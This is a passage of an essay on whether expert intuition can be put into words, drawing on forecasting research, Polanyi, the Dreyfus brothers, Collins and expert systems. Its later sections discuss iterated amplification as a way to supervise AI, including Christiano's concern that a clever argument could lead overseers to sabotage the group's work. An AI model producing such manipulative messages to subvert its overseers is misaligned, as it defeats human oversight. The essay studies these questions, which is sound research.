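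Shorter-term forecasts provide much more evidence of skill. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed a 2011–2015 forecasting tournament whose questions about world events stayed open for weeks or months. Forecasters' accuracy in one season correlated with their accuracy in the next at 0.70 on average. The accuracy measure also depended on how many questions a person answered, which may explain some of this consistency, but luck alone could not produce it.

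Experts on a subject don't necessarily forecast it better than skilled generalists. In 2022 a tournament on threats to humanity brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that the two groups were almost equally accurate on the 38 questions that had been resolved, and that both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that current trends would continue. Both groups also underestimated AI. In July 2025 AI systems achieved a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%.

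### Skill at one task and not at another

"Politics" is therefore too broad a category to have a single level of validity, and the same is true of most professions. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that researchers disagreed about experts partly because they had studied different kinds of work. Those who studied decisions had looked mostly at fields such as clinical psychology, and those who studied thinking had looked at fields such as physics. He sorted professions by how well their experienced members performed:

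- **Good performance:** livestock judges, soil judges, grain inspectors, astronomers, physicists, mathematicians, test pilots, chess masters, accountants, photo interpreters and insurance analysts.
- **Poor performance:** stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts.
- **Both:** nurses, physicians and auditors.

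People in the first group tend to have predictable problems, repetitive tasks and good feedback. They also more often judge objects rather than human behaviour, and work on problems they can split into parts. These advantages usually occur together, so comparing professions can't show which matters most. But if splitting a problem into parts does go with good intuition, expert intuition may work best in many of the same fields where explicit analysis also works well.

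Kahneman and Klein call a mixed record like the auditors' "fractionated expertise" and think it is the norm. An auditor may be good at checking the money that customers owe a company but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. Financial analysts may judge correctly that a company will do well but wrongly assume that they can also judge whether its shares are cheap.

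The analyst can easily miss the boundary between two such tasks, because he or she uses the same knowledge for both and has often been right about the first. Feedback on the second is slower and more ambiguous, so it does little to correct the analyst's confidence.

### Why confidence is a poor guide

A wrong intuition can feel exactly like a right one. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. About half the students at top American universities get this wrong, and up to 90% do at less selective ones, although checking the answer takes only a few seconds.

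Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence often depends on how well the information fits together, not on how good it is. For example, an interviewer may notice that a candidate is well dressed, speaks fluently and seems relaxed. These observations fit together, but all three may come from the candidate having been to many interviews. The interviewer feels surer after each one without learning much about how the candidate would do the job.

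Some professionals seem to know their limits. Weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists typically resist requests for judgments outside their field. Kahneman and Klein associate this with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes. Confidence may therefore be some guide to accuracy in settings where intuitions are already likely to be good, but it can't be used to identify those settings.

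### Whether a sound intuition can be stated

As part of their first condition, Kahneman and Klein assume that someone could in principle specify the cues behind a skilled intuition. This suggests that interviews and analysis, senses (b) and (c), can succeed where valid cues exist. Kahneman and Klein expect researchers who study how professionals think to find useful cues among nurses and firefighters, but not among stock traders, who have none.

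How much this implies depends on what counts as specifying a cue. A video of a baby specifies the cues completely in the sense that it contains whatever a nurse could see, but nobody could learn from it alone which features matter. A short list of named signs would be far more useful, but the two conditions do not guarantee that such a list exists or that a novice could use it, as sense (d) requires.

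In practice, Klein and Kahneman disagree about when people need checklists. In an interview with the consulting firm McKinsey, Klein says that a checklist specifies what to do if a condition holds, but that in complex situations people need expertise to know whether it does. He still wants pilots to use one before take-off. Kahneman replies that people need checklists most in uncertain situations, because a checklist may stop them from becoming overconfident. He means questions about how people reached a decision, such as whether their information came from independent sources, which an outsider can ask without the expert's skill.

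Whether an intuition is sound and whether the person can say what it rests on are separate matters, and all four combinations occur.

| | The person can state the basis | The person cannot state the basis |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound** | A fire commander expects the smoke to turn whitish when water reaches the source of the fire. | A nurse senses that a premature baby is ill, but can't say why until an interviewer asks about details. |
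| **Unsound** | The physician predicts typhoid from the look of a patient's tongue. | A person's estimate of car prices follows a number in an earlier question. |

The last example comes from research on anchoring. If an interviewer first asks people whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000, they then estimate a much higher average price than if the question mentions $30,000. The high figure makes people think of Mercedes and BMWs, while the low one makes them think of Volkswagens. People confidently deny that the figure affected their estimates.

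The physician could state his cue clearly and truthfully, and other doctors could have learned it from him. Asking him for his reasons would have made his method look more scientific without revealing what was wrong with it.

### Explanations and track records

Karvetski and colleagues tested how well people can judge a forecast by its explanation. Tournament participants had rated 5,190 written explanations for usefulness without seeing the accompanying probabilities. The average rating correlated only 0.07 with the accuracy of the forecast. Raters strongly preferred longer explanations. The square root of the word count correlated 0.62 with their ratings but hardly at all with accuracy. Raters also gave almost no weight to extreme confidence, the feature that most strongly predicted an inaccurate forecast when the researchers considered all the features together.

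Chance has a large effect on any single forecast, so the figure of 0.07 is better than it looks. Even a forecaster's accuracy in the previous season correlated only about 0.13 with the accuracy of one new forecast. When Karvetski and colleagues averaged the ratings of at least ten explanations by the same person, the correlation with that person's accuracy rose to 0.40. In a later study with different questions, the correlation for single explanations was also higher, at 0.19.

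Explanations do contain some evidence of skill, although length and polish are poor signs of it. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o score the same explanations for patterns such as oversimplifying or using specific facts, and a formula based on these scores reached 0.23. The comparison favours the model, which was given the probabilities and could check whether they fitted the reasons. The formula was also much better at identifying bad forecasts than the best ones, so a poor explanation is much stronger evidence against a forecaster's skill than a good one is for it.

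A track record can justify trust without any explanation. Hatcheries paid chick sexers by results and did not need to know how they did it. In the tournament, a forecaster's past accuracy predicted later accuracy better (0.70) than the scores for their explanations did (0.55). People can judge AI systems in the same way. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) checks forecasts by AI models and people against what later happened. The forecasting company Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts date from 2024, but the dispute is about accuracy, not about whether the models can explain their forecasts.

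A record can also mislead, as the physician's perfect one did. Luck alone can produce a good record. If 1,000 investors each have an even chance of beating the market every year, about one of them will beat it ten years in a row. A record on one kind of question also may not carry over to another. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions had practically no correlation with their views on the risks facing humanity by 2100, so it gave little help in deciding whose long-term view to believe.

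### Problems in applying the conditions

To use the first condition, we need to know how valid an environment is before we trust anyone's intuitions about it. Kahneman and Klein admit that this isn't always easy, and that nobody could be sure beforehand what Tetlock's study would find. They inferred that political events were unpredictable largely from experts' repeated failure to predict them. But experts can also fail because they overlook cues or use them badly. If a person or formula predicts well, valid cues must exist, but if everyone fails, the cues may be either missing or undiscovered.

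Old forecasts are of limited help in judging whether an intuition is valid. When Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, reviewed long-range forecasting, it found that many past forecasts were too vague to score and that others depended on information that is no longer available. The problem is worst for decisions whose results take decades to appear, where a reliable guide to validity would be most useful.

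Naturalistic researchers rely on colleagues to identify experts. Colleagues might say, for example, that a fire would have done less damage if a certain captain had been in charge. Kahneman and Klein require this consensus to reflect real success, even if nobody has measured that success. Colleagues may be good judges when results are visible, as at a fire, but when they aren't, people can earn a reputation by seeming sure of themselves. In the McKinsey interview, both men agree that senior executives are good at making others confident in their judgment, even without a strong basis for it.

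David Weiss and Shanteau proposed that when nobody knows the right answers, an expert should at least judge similar cases alike and different cases differently. This standard would expose someone who is guessing, but not someone who consistently relies on a worthless cue. The physician who read tongues had an excellent reputation, and he would also have met this standard if he read them the same way every time.

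## Whether some expertise cannot be put into words at all

An expert's knowledge may be hard to put into words because there is too much of it to write down in practice, or because it is of a kind that words can't express even in principle. More time, more interviewers or a computer would help with the first problem but not the second. People who call expertise "tacit", meaning that it shows in what a person does but the person can't fully state it, often leave it unclear which problem they have in mind.

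### Writing down a master's patterns

By a rough estimate, a chess master knows about 50,000 patterns. Dictating them at one a minute would take about 833 hours, or 21 working weeks, which is far less than the 10,000 hours that Simon and Chase thought it takes to acquire the skill. At 40 words per pattern, the list would fill about 20 ordinary books.

Chess masters couldn't really list from memory the groups of pieces they recognize, but a computer can compile a list of such groups without asking anyone. In *Expertise and Intuition*, Gobet and Chassy describe CHREST, a program that moves a simulated eye over positions from master games and stores the groups of pieces it finds. Anyone can read the stored groups.

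Such a list contains no moves. A related program, CHUMP, learns which moves masters played when each pattern was on the board. If the patterns in a new position suggest different moves, CHUMP chooses by counting how many patterns support each move and how often those patterns and the move occurred together in training. It can play chess this way, but badly. Gobet and Chassy attribute this to CHUMP not looking ahead and learning only a small part of what masters know, which also includes plans and general concepts.

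CHUMP's method of counting votes is crude because one pattern can change what another means. If every pair of patterns needed its own entry, the list would have 1.25 billion entries, and dictating it would take about 2,400 years without a break. But masters can't have learned the pairs one at a time. Even at one pair a second, they would have covered less than 3% in ten thousand hours (36 million seconds). They must handle most combinations in a more compact way, perhaps by calculating or by sensing which pattern matters more. So the number of combinations doesn't show that this part of their knowledge is too large to state.

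A reader would also have to find the right entries in time. Checking all 50,000 at one a second would take nearly 14 hours for a single position. With a good index, the reader could find an entry by answering 16 yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a white pawn on f2?", since 16 answers are enough to distinguish 65,536 entries. At five seconds per question, finding five patterns would take just under seven minutes. But the masters in Gobet's Swiss study examined 58 positions on average before choosing a move, and looking up five patterns for each would take more than six hours.

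So a complete list might be useful to a computer and still not meet sense (d) of articulation, which requires that it teach a novice to play. *Three Views on Expertise* (Gobet, 2017) quotes a similar example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who imagined a player who memorises every rule and maxim that a clever opponent could offer and can recite them all on demand, but still plays stupidly.

Chess is also an unusually easy case for an index, because anyone can see whether there is a pawn on f2. Even a short index wouldn't help a novice firefighter if using it depended on knowing whether the roof felt spongy, because a novice couldn't tell.

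### What we rely on without noticing

The best-known argument that words are the wrong medium comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, starts from the observation that there are things we know but cannot tell, such as how to ride a bicycle. His argument has four steps:

1. When we do or recognise something, we attend to the whole and merely rely on the details. A cyclist attends to riding and relies on many small muscle movements.
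2. We can say what we are attending to, but often not what we are relying on.
3. If we turn our attention to the details, they stop contributing to the whole. Anyone who says "table" twenty times while listening to the sound finds that the word loses its meaning.
4. Someone else may identify the details for us, but a learner still has to put them together, and no instruction can do this for the learner.

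Simon could accept the first two steps, since he also thought that we recognise a friend without knowing which features we used. The third step shows only that we can't use a skill and study it at the same time. Polanyi accepts that researchers can identify some of a skill's movements by studying it, and that we may be able to find out how we keep our balance.

One of his favourite experiments even supports the other side. Richard Lazarus and Robert McCleary briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. People began to anticipate the shock but couldn't identify the syllables that led to it, so unaided report, sense (a), failed completely. Yet the knowledge was easy to state, since the experimenters had chosen those syllables and could have listed them.

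Faces are harder to put into words. The British police had a file of 550 facial features, such as different eyes and chins, from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but Polanyi notes that the likeness was only one clue among others. Klaus Fuchs, who had passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice and recognised the man only when he saw a film of him walking. A catalogue of features can evidently leave out what makes someone recognisable, though this may only mean that it had the wrong features.

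Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, gives the formula r ∝ v²/α for staying upright on a bicycle. A rider who is tipping over by an angle α should steer towards that side, in a curve whose radius r is proportional to the square of the speed v divided by the angle. At twice the speed, the curve should be four times as wide for the same angle. Nobody learns to cycle from this formula. Polanyi concludes that explicit knowledge is useful only to someone who can already understand and apply it, so all knowledge is either tacit or rests on tacit knowledge.

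How much a statement can teach depends on what the reader can already do. That also applies to instructions for boiling an egg, so it can't show that expertise is especially hard to state. Polanyi thought that neither words nor pictures could convey how to identify diseases, rocks, plants or animals. The one-page guide to sexing chicks is a counterexample, and it worked because its readers could already tell a round shape from a flat one.

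### Experts without rules

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher, and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician, made a stronger claim about experts in particular. They argued that experts normally follow no rules at all, not even unconscious ones. Dreyfus (2004), in *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition*, describes how people learn a skill such as driving:

- A novice follows rules about things anyone can recognise, such as changing gear when the speedometer shows ten miles an hour.
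- An advanced beginner also listens for whether the engine is racing or straining, which people learn from examples.
- A competent driver chooses what to concentrate on, such as speed when leaving a motorway.
- A proficient driver feels immediately that the car is going too fast on a wet curve, but still has to decide whether to brake.
- An expert's foot simply comes off the accelerator.

On this account, experience teaches people to distinguish more situations than anyone could name, and each situation comes to prompt its own response, so experts no longer need rules. According to Dreyfus and Dreyfus, in *From Socrates to Expert Systems*, an expert who has to state rules can only give the ones taught to beginners, so a program built from those rules would be competent at best.

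Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus's evidence is mostly descriptions of how skills feel from the inside. They also report an informal experiment in which Julio Kaplan, an international master, played chess at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard at about one a second. He more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. Gobet and Chassy object that the brothers give too few details, such as how much weaker the opponent was. In larger controlled experiments, players chose substantially worse moves when a second task occupied their general attention.

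Dreyfus and Dreyfus disagree with Simon less than they seem to. They say that experts distinguish thousands of special cases, and Stuart Dreyfus suggests that a chess expert can tell apart about 100,000 types of position. In Simon's theory, a familiar pattern that brings a move to mind counts as a rule, even if nobody has stated it. By that definition, 100,000 types of position, each with its own response, would be a very long list of rules.

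The main disagreement is over whether experts recognise a situation from its parts. The Dreyfus brothers held that a master stores a chess position as an unanalysable whole. The evidence is mostly against this. Players have good memory for boards that Saariluoma pieced together from different games, and they make larger errors on crowded boards. Gobet and Chassy add that the brain recognises faces and words in a series of specialised steps. But even if experts do recognise situations from their parts, we may have no names for those parts.

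The brothers originally made a more cautious claim. In *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1980) admit that no argument of principle rules out the brain storing its experience as abstract rules. They say only that no experimental evidence shows that it does. Hubert Dreyfus also thought that programs that search through possibilities could never play games such as chess at expert level, and Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov proved him wrong. This doesn't show that Kasparov followed rules, because Deep Blue examined far more positions than a person can.

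The two sides also disagree about what the theory says. Gobet criticises the Dreyfus brothers for denying that masters look ahead. Dreyfus and Rousse (2018) reply that the brothers' 1986 book describes masters examining sequences of moves and then judging the resulting positions intuitively. If so, the brothers' account of chess is close to Simon's.

Barbara Montero and C. D. A. Evans take the other extreme position, that experts follow conscious rules and can always justify their decisions. Gobet answers with an experiment in which chess players found a familiar solution to a problem and then tried to find a better one. They said they were looking for one, but a camera recorded their eyes returning to the squares that mattered for the familiar solution, so their reports of what was guiding them were wrong.

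### Three reasons for not telling

The sociologist Harry Collins thinks that the word "tacit" covers several kinds of knowledge that feel alike but are different. In the 1970s he studied British laboratories trying to copy a new type of laser. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, he found that no scientist succeeded using written sources alone, and that all who succeeded had learned something essential through personal contact. For example, one electrical lead had to be short, and some builders got this right by copying existing lasers without knowing it mattered.

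Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, distinguishes three kinds:

- **Relational:** people could describe it but haven't, perhaps because it is secret or because they don't realise that someone else needs it.
- **Somatic:** our bodies can do it, but we can't describe how, as with balancing on a bicycle.
- **Collective:** it belongs to a society, and people acquire it by living there. Examples are how to use a language and how to cycle in traffic.

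In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins argues that relational and somatic knowledge can both become explicit in principle. Relational knowledge becomes explicit if someone simply asks the right question or gives away the secret. The obstacle to making somatic knowledge explicit is the human body, since a robot with fast enough reactions might be able to ride a bicycle using Polanyi's formula. Collective knowledge can't become explicit "as far as we can foresee", because nobody knows how to explain the social judgments it depends on. For example, machines can do much of a master baker's work, but they can't decide how much a loaf may vary and still be acceptable.

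If Collins is right, chess provides little support for the idea that some expertise can't be put into words, because the patterns a master recognizes don't depend on what a society finds acceptable. Some of the nurses' cues seem to have been relational, since the nurses could name them when asked about particular babies. Collective knowledge probably matters more to a tutor who has to judge which reply a child will find encouraging.

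*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* contains a good objection to how Collins treats somatic knowledge. A machine can type by following rules, but skilled typists don't find the keys by following those rules, and the machine's existence doesn't make their knowledge any less tacit. The same objection applies to Simon's programs.

Simon's side can accept much of what Collins says. Gobet agrees that experts can't put some of their knowledge into statements, but thinks programs could acquire it from suitable examples, such as masters' games. Language models have since learned a great deal of collective knowledge about language from text. Collins counts mechanisation as one way of making knowledge explicit, so by his standard much of this knowledge may now be explicit, although nobody can read it in the model as a set of rules.

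### Expert systems

In the 1970s and 1980s, computer scientists tried on a large scale to write down what experts know. They built expert systems, programs that apply rules obtained from specialists. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist, turned the answers into if-then rules, and ran the program on some cases. The specialist then explained what was wrong with the results, and the engineer revised the rules and tried again.

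MYCIN, one of the most successful expert systems, recommended antibiotics for serious infections. One of its rules was that if a bacterium is round, grows in chains and is Gram-positive (a result of a standard staining test), there is suggestive evidence, with a certainty of 0.7 out of 1, that it is a streptococcus. In 1979 Victor Yu and colleagues tested the program on ten patients with meningitis. Eight outside specialists judged the proposed treatments without knowing where they came from. They rated MYCIN's acceptable 65% of the time, compared with between 42.5% and 62.5% for five specialists at Stanford, where researchers had developed the program.

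Ten patients are too few to show that MYCIN was better, but the result is hard to reconcile with Dreyfus and Dreyfus's claim that expert systems are never as good as experts. MYCIN's limits fit their view better. Its rules contained the specialists' reasoning about the evidence but not the skill needed to observe it, so someone else had to look through the microscope and see that the bacteria formed chains, and a doctor had to type in the findings.

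Getting rules out of experts was the slowest part of building expert systems, and engineers called it the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Dreyfus and Dreyfus quote Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of these systems, on the problem. When he suggested a rule to an expert, the expert would agree, but add that anyone who saw enough patients would find that it wasn't true after all. At that point, Feigenbaum wrote, the knowledge "threatens to become ten thousand special cases."

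The brothers concluded that experts have no rules to give. Feigenbaum thought that the rules had become automatic, as they do when we learn to tie our shoes, and that experts no longer had conscious access to them. But part of the problem may also have been the time needed to collect the rules. If an expert and an engineer spent an hour on each of ten thousand special cases, the work would take about five years, which is a long time but not impossible. Each new rule can also conflict with older ones, so the work gets harder as the list grows.

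Expert systems were also brittle, meaning they could fail badly on cases their builders hadn't foreseen. This would happen even if the experts had stated every rule they knew, because a person can respond to a strange case by thinking it through afresh instead of applying a known rule. Brittleness therefore doesn't show that the experts had knowledge they couldn't put into words.

Methods other than interviews have captured some of the knowledge that interviews missed. Goldberg's formulas predicted clinicians' judgments, and CHREST learned readable patterns from records of games. If that knowledge were impossible to state, these methods should have failed too, so much of the difficulty was in the interviews. These successes are still narrow, and nobody has yet used any method to produce a full set of readable rules for the judgment of a nurse or a fire commander.

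### Readable rules and language models

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, draws a much stronger conclusion from the history of expert systems. The argument is a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose that someone could fully explain a large language model.
2. A full explanation would be a set of human-readable rules that completely describes what the model does on every input.
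3. Such a set of rules would be equivalent to an expert system.
4. Expert systems are weaker than language models.
5. The rules therefore can't describe everything the model does, which contradicts the supposition.

Cheng concludes that the valuable abilities of language models are exactly the ones that readable rules can't capture.

In this argument, "expert system" can mean any program made of readable rules, or only the ones people actually built, mostly from interviews. The ones people built were weaker than language models, but that reflects what people managed to write down and doesn't show that every possible set of rules would be weaker.

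Chess endings show that a complete set of readable rules can play far better than experts. For endings with only a few pieces, computers have worked out the best play from every possible position. Each result is a readable rule of the form "with the pieces on these squares, play this move". Gobet and Chassy report that in the ending of king and queen against king and rook, which textbooks treat as elementary, even world-class grandmasters took on average four times as long to win as perfect play requires. These endings are a tiny part of chess, however, and language may be very different.

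A language model is, in one sense, a counterexample. It runs on ordinary computers as a very long series of simple calculations with stored numbers. If written out, these calculations would be rules that describe the model's behaviour completely, and anyone could follow a single step. Cheng could reply that the rules don't count as readable because nobody could understand billions of them together. But then the obstacle is size, and Cheng explicitly rejects size as the reason tacit knowledge is tacit.

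Cheng's own explanation is that the conditions behind a skill all vary continuously and depend on one another. Cheng's example is Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi*. The best angle for his wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the knife is, which depends on how hard he has just pushed. According to Cheng, separate if-then rules can't capture this process even in principle.

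If-then rules may well be a clumsy way to describe Cook Ding's cutting, but there are other kinds of statement. Polanyi's bicycle formula relates three continuously varying quantities in one line, and Newton's law of gravity describes planets that all pull on one another at once. Cheng regards formulas, too, as discrete tools that can only approximate a continuous world. But language models run on digital computers, which also work with discrete numbers, so discreteness can't prevent a set of rules from matching a language model.

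The conclusion would not follow even if the premises were true. Rules that correctly predicted 99 out of every 100 of a model's answers would be incomplete, yet they might include nearly everything that makes the model useful. Cheng does not measure how much readable rules can capture. Researchers could do so by applying test (c) to a language model, writing the rules and then counting how many of the model's new answers they predict.

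## Whether a tree of questions could replace an expert's experience

Iterated amplification doesn't require anyone to write down everything an expert knows. A question tree only has to reach judgments as good as the expert's, and its members can get there in their own way. Some AI safety researchers doubt that they could if the expert relies on intuition. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some expert judgments depend on patterns that the expert learned from years of feedback.
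2. The expert can't state these patterns.
3. A question tree can use only what its members can state or work out in a short time.
4. So the tree can't reproduce these judgments.

If the argument is right, decomposition, which is sense (e) of articulation, fails for these judgments. This matters for AI because an AI system also learns from feedback, usually on far more examples than any person will see. A tree of questions that can't match a human expert will have even more trouble matching such a system, and it would have to match the system to supervise it properly.

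### Ramanujan, translation and steps that nobody can divide

The usual example is the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan. Someone gave him a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The numbers to the left of one house, x, have the same sum as the numbers to its right. Ramanujan answered with a continued fraction (a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on) that solves the puzzle for streets of any length. He said he knew at once that the answer was a continued fraction, and when he asked himself which one, it came to mind.

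Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used this story on a podcast to explain why people doubt decomposition. Rafael Harth's *Intuition* quotes him as saying that such flashes would be "the hard cases". Alex Zhu distinguishes finding a result from verifying it in *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*. Mathematicians have proved nearly all of Ramanujan's roughly 3,900 results, so explicit reasoning can verify them. But Zhu sees no reason to think it could have found them.

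A group without any insight could still solve the street puzzle. The two totals are equal when x² = n(n+1)/2, so 451 people could each take one value of n and check whether n(n+1)/2 is a perfect square. Only n = 288 works, which gives house 204. But this search would not give the group Ramanujan's general solution. The continued fraction for √2, cut off at successive points, gives 3/2, 7/5, 17/12, 41/29, 99/70, 239/169 and 577/408. Every second fraction, starting with 3/2, has the form (2n+1)/2x for a street that works, and 577/408 is the one for 288 houses. The group could look this method up, because textbooks now teach it, but results that were new to everyone are harder cases.

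In *Universality and security amplification*, Paul Christiano discusses another example, which he credits to Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety. Someone who learns to translate by seeing many English phrases with their French translations may have no access to what they have learned except by translating. Christiano accepts that such a person has no hope of breaking the task down.

Harth's *Intuition* extends the point to all thinking. We notice the result of each mental step but not how we reached it. Most people know that 8 × 5 = 40 in one such step, and a professional chess player senses how promising a position is in the same way. Splitting a question never removes these steps, because someone still has to combine the answers. The members of a tree can either learn new steps of this kind or rely on those they already have. Learning new ones usually takes long experience, perhaps thousands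 of hours, and the members don't have that much time.

### How well the premises hold up

Research on expertise supports the first premise in chess, and probably in firefighting and nursing. But the premise applies only where feedback has been good enough for people to learn from. Christiano and his colleagues designed iterated amplification for tasks that lack a quick outside measure of success. By Kahneman and Klein's conditions, people rarely develop skilled intuitions about such tasks as a whole, so a tree of questions that left out their intuitions about the whole task might lose very little.

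A tree of questions could still leave out something important that an expert knows about the parts of a problem. An engineer judging a ten-year plan has probably seen the results of few such plans, but may have learned from dozens of shorter projects which kinds of work run late.

The second premise is often true when experts describe their skill without help. But other people can sometimes recover what the experts leave out. Interviewers did this for the neonatal nurses' cues, and Biederman and Shiffrar did it for chick sexing with their one-page rule. A tree of questions can include anything they recover, such as whether the bump in a picture is convex. The argument therefore works only if some skill depends on patterns that nobody can put into words. Researchers haven't shown that any skill does, but they haven't ruled it out.

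The third premise is wrong as stated, because members of a tree can be experts themselves. A translator can translate a sentence without explaining how, and a chess master can judge a position in five seconds. Harth thinks this helps only partly, since the tree starts with the expert's abilities but can't add much to them. That would be enough to match the best people in a field, but not to supervise an AI system that has learned things no person knows.

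An expert member also needs all the information the judgment depends on. A chess position fits easily into one question, but the feel of a spongy roof doesn't, and neither does the colour of a baby's skin if the members communicate only in text.

### Why Christiano would keep the pieces small

Christiano has a safety reason for not giving each expert a whole sentence or a whole case, which would be the simplest solution. He worries that some messages could make a person stop cooperating, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the group's work. Extra copies of the same person don't help, because they would all fall for the same argument. Short, simple questions leave less room for such an argument. In *Universality and security amplification*, he says he would feel fairly safe assuming that 100 million random questions contain no such message, but not that 10³⁰ questions contain none.

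Christiano therefore proposes to break tasks down even when this makes the answers worse. In the translation example, no member would see the whole sentence. After enough rounds of amplification, the system might know no French and be able to suggest only consulting a dictionary. He calls the result an "impoverished overseer", who can answer only the billion most common questions.

He thus accepts much of the argument's conclusion, but he answers that a tree can lose an ability and later get it back from outside, by learning to use books, data and human experts. This works only if enough simple questions and answers can add up to general intelligence, which he treats as an open question.

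In a discussion with Dai, Christiano sketched how a tree might translate a sentence. Its members would first work out what the sentence means and then express that meaning in the other language. They might ask whether a phrase is an idiom, which grammatical rule could have produced it, and where similar phrases occur in a database.

Dai suggested a sentence that begins "Some of the undisciplined children in his class couldn't sit still". It can mean that some of the undisciplined children were restless and others weren't, or that the undisciplined children were restless in general. Christiano's tree split the sentence after "class", listed possible meanings for each half, and combined them to produce the first reading. A fluent reader can see the second reading without this work, but Christiano said that finding it would take a much deeper tree, which might also need to search a very large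 database.

Dai also pointed out that it's hard for a tree to learn from mistakes. If customers send back bad translations, a neural network's training algorithm automatically adjusts all the network's internal numbers to reduce the error. In a tree, thousands of small answers may each have contributed a little to the wrong reading, and it's hard to know which to change. Another participant suggested starting from the correct translation and working backwards, asking at each point which answers would have had to be different. Dai thought this would run into many difficulties. If he's right, a tree that starts without the expert's experience also has no easy way to gain experience of its own.

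### Turning experience into background reading

Christiano has proposed another way to get at what a system could learn from a large set of examples. According to *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, which explains a simplified version, the aim is to answer as a person would after learning from all the data the model has seen. A computer searches for a text, Z, that helps a person predict the examples. The person never has to read all the examples, only to judge one at a time while assuming that Z is true. The person also judges how plausible Z is in itself. The computer looks for the text with the highest score:

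log P(Z) + the sum over all examples of log P(outcome | example, Z)

Suppose a hospital has records of 100 premature babies, and a computer has to predict from each record whether the baby had an infection. Without any background text, it gives the true outcome a probability of 0.6 each time, for a score of 100 × ln 0.6 = −51. With a page explaining which signs matter in combination, the probability rises to 0.8 and the score to −22. If the computer assigned the page beforehand only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, this adds ln 0.001 = −7, for a total of −29. That is still well above −51, so the computer would accept the page. With only 20 records, the scores would be −10 without the page and −11 with it, so the computer would reject it.

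The method combines analysis, sense (c), with teaching, sense (d), because the computer has to use the data to find a text that makes someone else judge well. The one-page guide to sexing chicks is the kind of text it should find. But the text can cover only cues that appear in the records. If nobody recorded that a baby had stopped crying on the scales, the computer can't discover that this matters.

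Christiano also warns that finding a good text may be much harder than training a network on the examples directly, and that someone who has read a few pages will still predict worse than someone who has practised on the examples for years. He would therefore let the text, Z, grow into a library that nobody reads in full, with AI systems debating what it implies for each case. He later said that to compete with a neural network, Z would probably have to look a lot like the network's internal numbers. It would then be about as hard for a person to read as the network. *Imitative Generalisation* describes the idea as "more of a research proposal than an algorithm".

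A reply to Zhu's post discusses a more direct route, in which the tree takes apart an AI system that has Ramanujan's kind of intuition to learn how that intuition operates. According to the reply, this work could grow much faster than the computation the system uses, because the tree's members might first have to develop new theory to understand the system.

### Replacing recognition with search in chess

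A tree can also do without an expert's patterns by trying every possibility. Suppose its members know only the rules of chess and how to count pieces, and each player has about 30 legal moves per turn. The question "What is White's best move?" splits into 30 questions, one about the position after each move. Each of these splits into 30 more, one for each of Black's replies. After each side has moved twice, there are 30⁴ = 810,000 positions.

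Someone has to evaluate each of the 810,000 positions. The other members then pass the values back up the tree, choosing the highest where it is White's turn and the lowest where it is Black's. At one minute per position, choosing a single move takes 13,500 hours of evaluation, more than Simon and Chase's 10,000 hours of practice. Looking two half-moves further would mean evaluating 729 million positions.

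Programs such as Stockfish stop examining a move as soon as they find a reply that makes it worse than a move they have already examined. If they always examined the best move first, they would need to evaluate only 1,799 of the 810,000 positions (30² + 30² − 1). But members who always knew which move to examine first would hardly need the tree. Most of the saving comes from recognizing which moves to consider. A master who considers three moves at every step has only 81 positions to evaluate.

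Counting pieces is also a poor way to evaluate some positions. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) gives the example of a fortress, an arrangement in which the side with fewer pieces can keep the other side out indefinitely. If members only count pieces, they will report that the side with more pieces is winning, however far ahead they look. A neural network in the paper finds the only move that saves the game and evaluates the position as a draw.

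Chess players can explain what a fortress is, so the members could ask whether the stronger side has any way to break in. But someone first has to suspect that the question is worth asking. Asking it about all 810,000 positions would waste an enormous amount of time, and chess has many other ideas like the fortress.

Search can replace a lot of an expert's recognition if it is fast enough. Deep Blue, for example, beat Kasparov by combining fast search with evaluation rules that people had largely written by hand. But people who answer questions in words are much slower than a computer, and most problems outside chess don't have a complete list of options to search.

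### Strong chess without search

Some neural networks play strong chess without trying out any moves. For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), researchers at Google DeepMind trained networks to imitate Stockfish's evaluations. Each network uses a fixed amount of calculation to estimate how good each move in a position is. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) compares the largest network with programs that search, and *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) reports that network's result against other programs.

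| System | Searches | Rating | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | Yes | 3652 | Programs |
| Leela Chess Zero | Yes | 3444 | Programs |
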